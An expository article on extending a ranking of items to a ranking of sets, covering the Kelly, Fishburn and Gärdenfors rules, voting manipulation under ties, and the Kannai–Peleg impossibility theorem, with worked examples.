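# From ranking items to ranking sets: rules for extending preferences, and when they misstate what a person wants

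## What a ranking of items says about sets

Preference extension, also called order lifting, is the problem of inferring how a person ranks sets of items from how that person ranks the individual items. It arises when people state preferences over single items but someone has to choose between sets. For example, colleges rank applicants individually but admit a whole class. Heirs can say which heirloom they like best, but the executor may give each heir several.

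Voting theory motivated much of the early work on this subject. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any voting rule that always names a single winner can be manipulated if there are at least three alternatives, each of them can win, and no voter is a dictator. The theorem does not cover the many voting rules that allow ties. Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025) explain in *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information* that whether a voter gains by lying under such a rule depends on how she compares one set of tied winners with another, but her ballot contains only a ranking of the candidates.

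### One preference, six answers

In the smallest case, a manager prefers job candidate x to job candidate y. How does she rank the sets {x}, {y} and {x, y}? Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) open their survey of the field, *Ranking Sets of Objects*, with this question and argue that six different answers are defensible. Their cases, adapted to the hiring example, are as follows, where ≻ means "is better than" and ~ means "is exactly as good as".

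- {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y}. The board will draw lots between the two. A manager who goes by expected utility, the average worth of the outcomes weighted by their chances, ranks the sets this way whatever the odds, so long as each candidate has some chance. The same order can arise without any lottery: the firm hires everyone in the set, and she thinks x an asset and y a liability.
- {x} ≻ {x, y} ~ {y}. The board draws lots, and she judges a set by the worst that can happen (the maximin criterion).
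- {x} ~ {x, y} ≻ {y}. The board draws lots, and she judges by the best that can happen (maximax). A less eccentric route to the same order is that {x, y} is a shortlist and she makes the pick. She will pick x, so the presence of y makes no difference to her. Economists call this the indirect-utility criterion.
- {x, y} ≻ {x} ≻ {y}. She makes the pick and likes having a choice, or suspects that she may change her mind, or fears that x will withdraw. Or the firm hires both and she is glad of both.
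- {x} ≻ {y} ≻ {x, y}. The firm hires both, and she wants neither.
- {x, y} ≻ {x} ~ {y}. She is comparing the sets purely by the freedom of choice they offer, and a shortlist of one offers none, whoever is on it.

The first five answers cover every position the pair {x, y} can take if {x} stays above {y}: above both single-candidate sets, level with {x}, between the two, level with {y}, or below both. So her preference for x over y does not by itself rule out any position for the pair.

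### Three readings of a set

Much of the disagreement among the six answers comes from different readings of what it means to "get" a set. Barberà and colleagues distinguish three readings by asking whether the members exclude one another and, if they do, who decides which one results.

On the uncertain-outcome reading, exactly one member of the set will come about, and the person does not choose which. On the menu reading, the person will later choose one member. On the bundle reading, the person receives all the members together. Other authors classify the readings slightly differently. Maly (2022), in a paper also titled *Ranking Sets of Objects*, contrasts a "disjunctive" interpretation, where the members are possible outcomes and one of them results, with a "conjunctive" one, which is the bundle reading. Endriss (2020), in his lecture slides for *Computational Social Choice 2020*, lists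 freedom of choice separately; here it counts as one way of valuing a menu.

Each interpretation of a set can justify three of the six rankings. If the board draws lots, the ranking depends on the manager's attitude to risk. If the set is a shortlist, it depends on whether she cares about anything besides the final pick. If the candidates are hired jointly, it depends on whether she wants them at all.

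### Terms

An item ranking is a person's order of single objects from best to worst, without ties unless the text mentions them. A set ranking is an order of sets of those objects. It is complete if it ranks every pair of sets, either with one above the other or as equally good, and partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. Being unranked differs from being equally good, because even a slight improvement to one of two equally good sets makes it the better one, while an unranked pair can stay unranked after such an improvement.

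An extension rule takes a ranking of items and returns a ranking of sets that agrees with it on one-item sets. In the definition that Berzi and colleagues use, {x} must be at least as good as {y} exactly when x is at least as good as y. This condition is weak because it applies only to one-item sets, so a rule could satisfy it and order all larger sets alphabetically. It does exclude the ranking by pure freedom of choice, which ranks {x} and {y} equally although the manager prefers x.

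*Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (Chang, 2026) tabulates eighteen schemes for comparing sets. At the strict end, one set is at least as good as another only if each of its members is at least as good as each member of the other. At the loose end, it is enough that one member of the first set is at least as good as one member of the second, so two sets can easily each be at least as good as the other.

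### How much is missing

A ranking of ten items covers 45 pairs of items. The same ten items form 1,023 non-empty sets, which form 522,753 pairs. With twenty items, there are 190 pairs of items and roughly 550 billion pairs of sets. This growth is the practical reason for extension rules because, as Maly points out, nobody can be expected to state a full ranking of the sets.

The number of the 522,753 comparisons that the item ranking settles depends heavily on the reading and on what we assume about the person.

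Menus are easy to compare if the person cares only about the item she finally chooses and her ranking of items will not change. She can then compare any two menus by their best items, though many pairs will tie.

Uncertain outcomes lie at the other extreme. In 1977 J. S. Kelly proposed a cautious rule, the strict scheme in Chang's table. It ranks two different sets only when every member of one is at least as good as every member of the other. Berzi and colleagues describe the resulting order as "far from being complete". With ten items, it ranks 9,207 of the 522,753 pairs of sets, or less than 2 per cent. Less cautious rules rank more pairs by assuming more about the odds or about the person's attitude to them.

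For bundles, suppose that every item is worth having and that swapping a member for a better item always improves the bundle, an assumption known as responsiveness. *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* (2016) defines the corresponding matching rule. One bundle is at least as good as another if each member of the second can be paired with a different member of the first that is at least as good. Equivalently, if you count each bundle's members while reading down the item ranking from the top, the first bundle's count is never lower than the second's. With ten items, this rule ranks 350,669 pairs of bundles, about two in three.

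The remaining third includes some ordinary choices. Let the item ranking be a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. The bundle {a, c} beats {b, d}, since a beats b and c beats d. But the rule does not rank {a, d} against {b, c}, because a is better than both b and c while d is worse than both. The rule settles even less when bundles differ in size. *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (2019) notes that a responsive preference may order such bundles in any way that respects monotonicity, the condition that having more is never worse. So it may rank the best item alone, {a}, above or below the next two together, {b, c}.

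### Unsupported comparisons and misrepresentations

Many extension rules rank two sets even when the item ranking and the stated assumptions leave their order open, because whoever uses the rule needs an answer. Such a ranking is an unsupported comparison. A misrepresentation is a derived ranking that contradicts how the person, on reflection, ranks the same two sets.

Endriss sets his students three test questions that illustrate the first of these. The item ranking is again a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, and the person will get one member of the set without controlling which. One question is whether {a} is better than {b, c}. It is, because a is better than both b and c. Another is whether {b} is better than {a, c}. It is under a worst-case rule but not under a best-case rule, and neither answer is supported unless someone has established that the person is a pessimist or an optimist.

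The answer to his last question, whether {a, b, d} is better than {a, c, d}, is not always yes, even though the only difference is that b replaces c. A person who considers only the best and worst members finds the two sets equally good. And if the odds can differ between the sets, item a might come up far more often in the second, which could well make it the better one to face.

An unsupported comparison can turn out to be correct, as a guess can, and a supported one can misrepresent what the person wants. Suppose a rule openly assumes responsiveness and derives that the bundle {a, c} beats {b, d}. The person disagrees, because b is a camera and d is the only lens that fits it. The comparison follows from the item ranking and the stated assumption, but it misrepresents her because her preferences don't satisfy the assumption. Studying the rule and its assumptions is therefore enough to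 find an unsupported comparison, but finding a misrepresentation takes evidence about what the person thinks of the sets themselves.

### Where the errors come from

Four gaps between item rankings and set rankings account for most of the trouble.

The first mistake is to misinterpret what it means to get a set. A person who prefers a to b and b to c will prefer {a} to {b, c} if she gets one member picked at random, but she may sensibly prefer {b, c} to {a} if she keeps every member.

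An item ranking also doesn't show how much better one item is than another. Suppose someone ranks a week by the sea above a week in the hills, and the hills above staying at home. Her ranking doesn't show whether she finds the hills nearly as good as the sea or barely better than home, so we can't tell from it whether she would choose the hills for certain over a coin toss between the sea and home.

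A ranking of items also has no zero point separating items worth having from items a person would rather do without. A manager who prefers x to y may want both, x alone, or neither. Barberà and colleagues describe two ways to add a zero point. One is to include the empty set ("hire nobody") among the sets to rank, so that a candidate is desirable if the manager prefers hiring that candidate alone to hiring nobody. The other is Peter Fishburn's signed orderings, which rank the exclusion of each item alongside the items themselves. The manager can then state that keeping y out matters more to her than hiring x.

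Finally, a ranking of items doesn't show how the worth of one item depends on what comes with it. A shopper may rank two left shoes above a right shoe, perhaps because the right one is scuffed, but she still wants one of each when she takes two home. Replacing ranks with scores can supply the missing distances and the missing zero, but no amount of detail about individual items can show how they interact.

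### Which ranking comes first

Calling a derived ranking a misrepresentation assumes that the person has a ranking of the sets for it to contradict. Barberà and colleagues describe two positions on this when they discuss sets whose members come as a group, such as committees and admitted classes. One position starts from preferences over sets. A single item is then a set with one member, the item ranking is part of the larger ranking, and the task is to find out how that part relates to the rest. The other position starts from preferences over single items and treats preferences over sets as the result of aggregating them in some suitable way. Barberà and colleagues feel that the choice between the two is often "a matter of presentation" and seldom a real disagreement.

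Researchers have also worked in the opposite direction, deriving a ranking of items from a ranking of sets. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Lewis Kornhauser, whom the survey discusses, begin with a ranking of whole committees and show that, under a separability condition, it induces a ranking of the possible members. Maly points to a newer literature on this problem, begun by Stefano Moretti and Meltem Öztürk in 2017.

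Chang's paper complicates the choice by treating the rule for deriving a ranking of sets from a ranking of items as a separate part of a person's evaluation. Its main example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem. A disease threatens 600 people; one programme saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the certain programme when the description counts survivors and the gamble when it counts deaths, though under both descriptions they would rank saving 600 above saving 200, and saving 200 above saving none. Chang's explanation is that people compare the worst outcomes under the first description and the best outcomes under the second. The paper proves, within a formal logic of preference, that changes in the ranking of outcomes cannot always reproduce the effect of switching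 rules.

The proof concerns the logic, and the claim that real respondents switch rules in this way is an interpretation of the experiment. The wording may instead change how much better one outcome seems than another, without changing their order. On either explanation, respondents asked only to rank the three outcomes would give the same ranking before and after they changed their minds about the programmes.

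## Ranking sets of possible outcomes

When an election ends in a tie, something other than the ballots has to settle it. Brandt and Lederer (2021) note in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* that in the United States, some tied state elections go to a lottery and the Vice President frequently breaks ties in the Senate. A voter who compares two possible ties is therefore comparing sets of possible outcomes.

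A set shows only which candidates might win. Barberà and colleagues concede that this leaves out how many circumstances would lead to each outcome. The rules below rest on different assumptions about that missing information. In the examples, the voter ranks the individual candidates a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d.

### Three cautious rules

Kelly's rule ranks one set above another only if every member of the first is at least as good as every member of the second. It ranks {a, b} above {b, c}, because the shared member b is the worst of the first set and the best of the second. Two different sets that share two or more members always stay unranked. Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, justifies the rule by supposing that the voter knows nothing about how a tie among a set's members will be broken. She can't assume that ties in two different sets would be broken in the same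 way, so she accepts only comparisons that hold whatever each member's odds of being chosen in either set.

Fishburn's rule ranks X above a different set Y when every member of X that is not in Y is better than every member of Y, and every member of X is better than every member of Y that is not in X. It ranks {a, b, c} above {b, c, d}, since a is better than everything in the second set and d is worse than everything in the first. Kelly's rule leaves the pair unranked because the first set contains c and the second contains b, which is better than c.

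The usual justification is that a chairperson will break either tie according to a fixed ranking of her own, which the voter doesn't know. If her favourite among the four candidates is b or c, she picks the same winner from both sets. If it is a, she picks a from {a, b, c} and someone the voter likes less from {b, c, d}. If it is d, she picks d from {b, c, d} and someone the voter likes more from {a, b, c}. The voter therefore never does worse with {a, b, c}, whatever the chair's ranking. Brandt and Lederer mention a second justification, in which the voter gives each candidate a fixed prior probability and assumes that these probabilities determine how every tie is broken.

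Endriss uses "Gärdenfors principle" for what most authors call Fishburn's rule. In his version, X is better than Y if one can get from X to Y by steps that each delete the best member or add a new worst one. For example, if a is preferred to b, b to c, and c to d, then {a, b, c} is better than {b, c, d}, because deleting a and then adding d turns the first set into the second.

The rule that most authors name after Peter Gärdenfors agrees with Fishburn's when one set contains the other. When neither set contains the other, it ranks X above Y if everything found only in X is better than everything found only in Y, regardless of the members they share. So it ranks {a, b, d} above {a, c, d}, because b is better than c. Fishburn's rule doesn't, because the chairperson might rank b first and a second. That chair would pick b from {a, b, d} but a from {a, c, d}, and the voter prefers a to b.

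Ignoring shared members makes sense if each of them has the same chance of winning in both ties. Giving all the tied candidates equal chances does not guarantee this, because the sets may differ in size. Gärdenfors's rule ranks {a, b, c} above {a, d}, since b and c are both better than d. But with equal chances, a wins {a, b, c} one time in three and {a, d} one time in two. If the voter values a at 10, b at 2, c at 1 and d at 0, then {a, b, c} is worth 4⅓ on average and {a, d} is worth 5.

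Fishburn's rule keeps every comparison that Kelly's makes, and Gärdenfors's keeps every comparison that Fishburn's makes. Four items form 15 non-empty sets, which make 105 pairs. Kelly's rule ranks 45 of these pairs, Fishburn's 58 and Gärdenfors's 77. With ten items, Kelly's rule ranks less than 2 per cent of the pairs, Fishburn's about 4 per cent and Gärdenfors's about 28 per cent.

### Rules that always give an answer

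Maximin ranks sets by their worst member, which suits a voter who expects every tie to go against her. The rule is coarse because it ranks all eight sets that contain d equally, at the bottom, so {a, d} is no better than {d}. Maximax ranks sets by their best member, which suits a voter who expects to be lucky.

Best-then-worst also compares the best members, but breaks ties by comparing the worst. It ranks {a, b} above {a, c}, and {a, c} above {b}. Barberà and colleagues describe it as uncertainty-seeking, because it always ranks a gamble between a better and a worse outcome above a guaranteed middle outcome. Worst-then-best reverses the order of comparison and always ranks the guaranteed outcome higher.

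Best-then-worst favors gambles less consistently than this description suggests. The rule ranks {b, d} above {c} because b is better than c. If a is added to both sets, their best members are the same, so the rule compares their worst members and ranks the safer set {a, c} above {a, b, d}. This violates independence, the condition that adding the same item to two sets never strictly reverses their order. Barberà and colleagues repeat a theorem that says the rule satisfies independence. Maly points out that the theorem is false, crediting Ritxar Arlegi with finding the error in 2003, and gives a counterexample of this kind.

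The last rule treats every outcome in a set as equally likely and ranks sets by their average utility, where an outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the voter values it. The table shows which set each rule ranks higher in each of four test pairs.

| Pair | Kelly | Fishburn | Gärdenfors | Maximin | Maximax | Best-then-worst | Equal-chance average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
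| {a} and {b, c} | {a} | {a} | {a} | {a} | {a} | {a} | {a} |
| {a, b, c} and {b, c, d} | unranked | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} |
| {a, b, d} and {a, c, d} | unranked | unranked | {a, b, d} | equal | equal | equal | {a, b, d} |
| {b} and {a, c} | unranked | unranked | unranked | {b} | {a, c} | {a, c} | depends on utilities |

For the last pair, let a be worth 10 and c be worth 0, so {a, c} is worth 5 on average. If b is worth 4, the voter prefers {a, c}; if b is worth 6, she prefers b. Both values of b fit her ranking of the items. In expected-utility theory, they also reflect her attitude to risk. Valuing b at 6 means she is indifferent between b and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a and a 40 per cent chance of c.

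If every item in a set is equally likely to be the outcome, the item ranking alone settles the order of 78 of the 105 pairs of sets. The order of the other 27 depends on the utilities assigned to the items.

Beliefs about the tie-break can also change the answer. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) studies voters who attach a probability to every candidate and, for any tie, rescale the tied candidates' probabilities to add up to one. In one example, three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1. If the voter gives them equal probabilities, a tie between the best and the worst is worth 2, the same as the middle outcome. If the probabilities are instead 0.2 for the best, 0.3 for the middle and 0.5 for the worst, the same tie is worth only about 1.57.

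### When a false ballot counts as a gain

A voter manipulates an election if she submits a false ranking and gets a result that she truly prefers. Sometimes the new result is better for her under every rule for ranking sets. Brandt and Lederer describe five voters under plurality, where the candidate with the most first places wins. Two voters rank a first and two rank c first. The fifth ranks b first, c second and a last, so an honest vote produces a tie between a and c. If she puts c first instead, c wins alone. This is a gain even under Kelly's rule, since her second choice is now certain to win and her last choice no longer can.

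Other cases are less clear. The *top cycle* is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group in a majority vote. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so the top cycle contains all three candidates. If the first voter swaps a and b on her ballot, b beats both rivals, and the top cycle contains only b.

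Suppose a voter who prefers a to b and b to c casts a false ballot that changes the set of possible winners from {a, b, c} to {b}. The Kelly, Fishburn and Gärdenfors rules all leave these two sets unranked. She gains if she judges sets by their worst member (maximin), because c can no longer win, but loses if she judges them by their best (maximax), because a can no longer win. If she instead goes by expected utility, with equal chances and utilities of 10 for a and 0 for c, the result depends on how much she values b. At 6, her expected utility rises from 5⅓ to 6, while at 4 it falls from 4⅔ to 4. An analyst who knows only her ranking of the items therefore can't tell whether the false ballot helped or hurt her.

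### Impossibility and escape

In 2000, John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz published the best-known negative result for voting rules that allow ties. In its usual textbook form, the theorem applies when there are at least three candidates and each of them wins outright for some set of ballots. If no voter can ever gain by lying, by either the maximax or the maximin standard, then there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

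Such a voter is weaker than a dictator, since other candidates may also win. The *omninomination rule*, which elects every candidate whom at least one voter ranks first, meets the conditions by giving this power to every voter, but it often decides very little. The top cycle gives no voter this power, and the maximin voter in the three-person election could manipulate it.

Brandt and Lederer object that theorems of this type assume too much about voters. The theorems rely on a voter with the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c being willing to lie to turn {a, c} into {b}, and perhaps no actual voter prefers {b} to {a, c}. The objection is fair, but a voter with this ranking who values b at 6 would tell that lie, so the item ranking alone doesn't rule it out either.

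Several attractive voting rules are safe from manipulation if only gains by Kelly's rule count. Brandt proves this for every rule that satisfies *set-monotonicity*, meaning that the set of winners stays the same when a voter moves a losing candidate down her ballot. The top cycle has this property, and so do the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set, which are more selective. Plurality lacks it, since the result of the five-voter election changed when the fifth voter moved the losing candidate b down.

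To prove this, suppose that a voter's false ballot changes the winners from Y to X, and that Kelly's rule ranks X above Y by her true preferences. Let m be the worst member of X, so that Y contains nothing she likes better than m. Now construct a third ballot with m and everything she truly likes better at the top, in the order of the false ballot, and everything else below, in her true order. Changing the true ballot to this one lowers only candidates outside Y, so the winners are still Y. Changing the false ballot to this one lowers only candidates outside X, so the winners are still X. But the third ballot can have only one result, so X and Y must be the same set, which means the false ballot did not change the winners.

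Fishburn's rule makes more comparisons, so more lies count as gains and fewer voting rules prevent voters from gaining by lying. Brandt and Lederer show that the top cycle is then the only voting rule for which no voter can gain by lying, the result depends only on the margins between pairs of candidates, copying the whole electorate doesn't change the result, and every set of candidates wins for some set of ballots. However, the top cycle can include a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate. Brandt and Lederer regard this as tolerable because most real elections have a candidate who beats all the others, and the top cycle then elects that candidate alone.

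These positive results assume that voters never rank two candidates as equal. Brandt shows that if ties are allowed and there are three or more candidates, no method can meet even Kelly's standard and always elect a candidate who beats all the others when one exists. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, add that any method that meets Kelly's standard and can elect each candidate alone must sometimes include among the winners a candidate who loses to every other.

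A method can also pass Kelly's test for a poor reason. With ten candidates, any method that always names at least seven winners passes, however it picks them, because two such sets share at least four members and Kelly's rule therefore never ranks one above the other. Brandt makes the general point in a remark, to construct odd examples. It also suggests a weakness in the test, since a voter could care a great deal about which seven candidates are tied.

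### Voters who know only the likely winners

The results so far assume that a voter who might lie knows everyone else's ballot. Berzi and colleagues assume she knows only which candidates would win if she voted honestly. She lies only if, across all the sets of other ballots consistent with what she knows, the false ballot sometimes gives a better result than the honest one and never gives a result that is worse or can't be ranked against it.

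By Kelly's standard, the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their positions on each ballot, can still be manipulated whenever there are at least three candidates. Plurality can too, whenever there are at least three candidates and at least four voters.

Under *negative plurality*, each voter vetoes her last choice, and the candidates with the fewest vetoes win. With four or more candidates, by contrast, a voter who knows only the winners can never manipulate this rule by Kelly's standard, but one who knows every ballot sometimes can, unless there are fewer voters than the number of candidates minus one.

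Fishburn's rule gives the opposite result in many of these cases. Suppose six voters are choosing among a, b, c and d, and our voter knows that an honest vote would produce a tie between a, b and c. This happens only if a, b and c get one veto each and d gets three, or if d gets all six. In both cases, if she vetoes c instead of d, the tie shrinks to a and b. By Fishburn's rule she has gained, because she ranks c below both a and b.

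Kelly's rule doesn't rank {a, b} against {a, b, c}, because the larger tie might have gone to a and the smaller one might go to b. For that to happen, removing c would have to change whether a or b wins. The verdict of safety therefore depends on a possibility that most voters would probably find far-fetched.

### Voters with complete rankings of sets

Karmokar and colleagues work at the other extreme, where voters can compare any two sets and report their set rankings directly. The voting rule may use chance to pick the winning set. They require that a set wins for certain if every voter ranks it first, and that no voter can gain by lying. If voters may hold any utilities and any beliefs about tie-breaks, only *random dictatorships* meet both requirements. These rules draw one voter, with fixed probabilities, and elect her favourite set.

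If all voters believe that tied candidates have equal chances, a few more rules qualify. The voting rule may draw two voters and declare a tie between their favourites. A somewhat larger family of rules also works with exactly three candidates and at least four voters, but not with four or more candidates.

A small example shows why the belief in equal chances matters. Suppose a rule has drawn two voters. The first values a at 10, b at 6 and c at 0, and the second's favourite is c. If the first voter reports honestly, the result is the tie {a, c}. With equal chances, this tie is worth 5 to her on average, and she can't do better, since naming b would give {b, c}, which is worth 3.

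Now suppose she believes that the person who breaks ties dislikes a, and her weights for a, b and c are 1, 4 and 5. The tie {a, c} is then worth about 1.7 to her and {b, c} about 2.7, so she names b, though her item ranking and utilities have not changed.

### A compromise that depends on unranked sets

In *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026) study where along a line to put something unpleasant, such as a landfill. Each person has a least-liked point and, on either side of it, prefers sites further away, so their favourite site is at one of the two ends. A rule that chooses a single site never chooses an interior one if it always chooses a site that is everyone's favourite and no one can gain by lying. They ask whether this still holds when the planner chooses a set of neighbouring sites.

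They assume responsiveness, as in the matching rule for bundles. Many complete rankings of sets fit this assumption, and Basu Mallik and colleagues use the term *responsive dominance* for the comparisons on which all these rankings agree. Suppose a planner must choose two adjacent plots from a row of four: the west pair {1, 2}, the middle pair {2, 3} or the east pair {3, 4}. A resident ranks the plots 1, 4, 3, 2 from best to worst. Both end pairs dominate the middle pair for her, but the west pair contains both her best plot and her worst. She prefers west if she compares the best plots first and east if she compares the worst plots first, so responsive dominance does not rank the two end pairs against each other.

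If everyone compares best plots first, the old result applies again and only the two end pairs can win. Under responsive dominance, the middle pair can win too. In an example from Basu Mallik and colleagues, one resident ranks the pairs west, middle, east and the other ranks them east, middle, west. The middle pair is a sensible compromise, and neither resident can gain by lying if her lies can lead only to the end pair she likes less. The example covers a single set of ballots and assumes which outcomes the lies could lead to.

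It can be extended to a complete rule for two residents:

- If their favourite plots are at the same end, that end wins.
- If their favourites are at opposite ends and both prefer the middle pair to the far end, the middle wins.
- If only one of them prefers the middle to the far end, her favourite end wins.
- If neither does, the west wins.

No resident can gain by lying if we judge gains by responsive dominance. But in the final case, the resident whose favourite is plot 4 could get the east pair by pretending to prefer the middle to the west. She wants that pair if she compares best plots first. The rule counts as safe only because responsive dominance doesn't record her preference between the two ends.

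### What to do with an unranked pair

Stephen Ching and Lin Zhou treated unranked pairs more strictly. Brandt and Lederer report that Ching and Zhou kept Fishburn's set ranking but required voters to prefer the honest result to every result they could get by lying, so an unranked pair counts against the voting rule. Only dictatorships and rules that ignore the ballots pass this test. With the same set ranking, the top cycle passes if unranked pairs are treated as harmless.

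A complete rule avoids that decision by adding assumptions that supply the missing comparisons. Maximin assumes that every voter is a pessimist, and maximax assumes that every voter is an optimist. An equal-chance average requires utilities and a belief about the tie-break, neither of which a ballot contains. If the voter has reported both, the resulting comparison between {b} and {a, c} reflects her own preferences. If she has reported only a ≻ b ≻ c, a cautious rule leaves the two sets unranked, while a complete rule assigns her an attitude to risk that she never expressed.

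## Why reasonable conditions on set rankings conflict

One can write down conditions that any sensible set ranking should meet and look for rankings that meet them all, instead of picking a rule and accepting whatever it implies. Two popular conditions, dominance and independence, each look harmless, but no complete set ranking satisfies both when there are six or more items. Kannai and Peleg (1984) proved this in *A note on the extension of an order on a set*, where they described the condition they combined with dominance as "very mild".

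### What the two conditions ask

Suppose a council will give a tenant one flat from a list, and she has no say in which. Under dominance, adding a flat better than everything on the list improves the list, and adding one worse than everything on it makes the list worse. A tenant who ranks lists by expected utility will agree, provided the new flat has some chance of being hers and adding it doesn't change the relative odds of the others.

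Independence, which best-then-worst violates, requires that adding the same flat to two lists not reverse her strict preference between them. A reversal would seem odd, because both lists have changed in the same way. Strict independence goes further and requires that her strict preference survive.

Barberà and colleagues report Peter Fishburn's observation that dominance and independence are in tension. Dominance tends to exclude rankings by the total worth of a set's members, since adding a poor but worthwhile item raises the total, while independence tends to exclude rankings by average worth. This does not rule out some other kind of ranking that meets both conditions.

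### The conflict with three items

Barberà and Pattanaik (1984), in *Extending an order on a Set to the power set*, showed that dominance and strict independence conflict as soon as there are three items:

- By dominance, {1, 2} is better than {1}.
- Add 3 to both sets. By strict independence, {1, 2, 3} is better than {1, 3}.
- By dominance, {3} is better than {2, 3}.
- Add 1 to both sets. By strict independence, {1, 3} is better than {1, 2, 3}.

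Adding item 2 makes {1} better but makes {3} worse. Strict independence requires both effects to carry over to {1, 3}, so {1, 2, 3} would have to be both better and worse than {1, 3}.

The proof does not assume that the set ranking is complete, so leaving some pairs unranked does not avoid the conflict. It also uses only simple dominance, a weaker requirement that restricts dominance to cases where one item is added to a one-item set.

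With ordinary independence, the same four steps show only that {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3} are each at least as good as the other. The two sets therefore tie, which is not yet a contradiction.

### The conflict with six items

Kannai and Peleg's proof begins by extending this tie to larger sets. They show in a lemma that if a set ranking satisfies dominance and independence, every set must tie with the pair of its best and worst members.

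Suppose items 1 to 4 are ordered from worst to best. Adding 2 and then 3 to {1} improves the set each time, because each new item is better than everything already there. So {1, 2, 3} is better than {1}, and if we add 4 to both, {1, 2, 3, 4} is at least as good as {1, 4}. Adding 3 and then 2 to {4} makes the set worse each time, because each new item is worse than everything already there. So {4} is better than {2, 3, 4}, and if we add 1 to both, {1, 4} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. Therefore {1, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4} tie. The same steps show that any set of three or more items ties with the set of just its worst and best items.

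The theorem concerns the comparison of {2, 5} with the single items in between, 3 and 4.

Suppose first that {4} is better than {2, 5}. If we add 1 to both, {1, 4} must be at least as good as {1, 2, 5}. By the lemma, {1, 4} ties with {1, 2, 3, 4}, and {1, 2, 5} ties with {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. So {1, 2, 3, 4} would be at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. But dominance makes the larger set strictly better, because it adds 5, which is better than everything in the smaller set. Therefore {4} is not better than {2, 5}, and because the ranking is complete, {2, 5} is at least as good as {4}.

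By dominance, {4} is better than {3, 4}, which is better than {3}. It follows that {2, 5} is better than {3}. Adding 6 to both sets leaves {2, 5, 6} at least as good as {3, 6}. By the lemma, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} would be at least as good as {3, 4, 5, 6}. But the first set adds only 2 to the second, and 2 is worse than everything in the second, so dominance makes the first strictly worse. This contradiction completes the proof.

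The argument also shows why the conflict begins at six items. If one item ranks above both members of a pair and another ranks below both, the pair must tie with each item between its members. With five items, {2, 4} must tie with {3}, which is possible. With six, {2, 5} must tie with both {3} and {4}, which is impossible because {4} is better than {3}.

### Which condition to doubt

The lemma is hard to accept even apart from the contradiction. With ten flats numbered from worst to best, it makes the list {1, 8, 9, 10} exactly as good as {1, 2, 3, 10}, because both run from 1 to 10. A tenant who thinks each flat on a list has a decent chance of being the one they get would much prefer the first list.

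If she treats the flats on any list as equally likely and ranks lists by average utility, she satisfies dominance but not independence. Suppose one list has a single flat worth 6 to her, and the other has two flats worth 5 and 5.5. She prefers the first list, since the second averages 5.25. The council then adds a flat worth 0 to both lists. The averages are now 3 and 3.5, so her preference reverses.

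Her reversal is not irrational. With equal chances, she has a one-in-two chance of getting the dreadful flat from the short list but only a one-in-three chance from the long one, so adding it did more damage to the short list, which she had preferred. Her preference could not have reversed this way if the lists had been the same length. Independence fails here because adding the same flat changes the two lists by different amounts.

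Dominance suits bundles poorly. It implies that adding a plain chair to a good lamp makes the bundle worse, but someone who receives both is usually better off than someone who receives only the lamp. Even strict independence holds for bundles if the values of the items add up, because adding the same new item to two bundles changes their values by the same amount. Dominance also doesn't suit menus if the person cares only about her final pick, since she can ignore a poor addition.

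Maly describes two situations where both conditions seem reasonable. In one, a person knows which outcomes an action might have but cannot or will not estimate their probabilities. A tie that an unknown chairperson will break is a similar case. In the other, each member of a committee will have some influence on its work, but nobody can tell in advance how much. Adding a weak member may then make the committee worse, as dominance requires, even though all its members serve together.

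The case for independence in these situations depends on the person having no view of the odds at all. A voter who considers every possible ranking by the chairperson equally likely thereby gives the tied candidates equal chances, so the example with 6, 5 and 5.5 applies to her. It also applies with a committee if she expects its members to share influence equally.

### Small sets of items and partial rankings

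With five items or fewer, a complete ranking can satisfy dominance and ordinary independence. Here is one for five items, from worst to best, in which every larger set ties with the pair of its best and worst members:

The sets rank in this order: {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2}, {2, 3}, then {3}, {2, 4} and {1, 5} tied, then {3, 4}, {4}, {2, 5}, {3, 5}, {4, 5}, {5}.

A tenant with this ranking would give up flat 4 for a list of flats 2 and 5, but would take flat 2 for certain over a list of flats 1 and 4. She accepts a risk to have a chance at the best flat, but not when she could end up with the worst. With five items, the two conditions rule out ranking {4} above {2, 5} or {1, 4} above {2}. If she finds flat 4 nearly as good as flat 5 and can't stand flat 2, every complete ranking that meets the conditions misrepresents her preferences.

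Barberà and colleagues show that the conditions conflict with as few as four items if we add neutrality, the condition that only the order of the items matters and not which items they are. By the same reasoning as before, {3} can't be better than {2, 4}, and {1, 3} can't be better than {2}. Both comparisons set a pair against a single item between its members, so neutrality requires the same result for both, which can only be a tie. Neutrality then also requires {1, 4} to tie with both {2} and {3}, which is impossible because one of those two items is better than the other.

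Dominance and ordinary independence can both hold for any number of items if the ranking doesn't have to be complete. One such partial ranking places a set at least as high as another if its best member is at least as good as the other's best and its worst is at least as good as the other's worst. This ranking does not compare {1, 3} with {2}, the comparison that caused the conflict.

For partial rankings, independence usually also requires that two sets ranked against each other stay ranked when the same item is added to both. Maly points out that the rules of Fishburn and Gärdenfors fail this requirement. Both rules rank {4} above {2, 4}, but after adding 1 to both sets, neither rule ranks {1, 4} against {1, 2, 4}.

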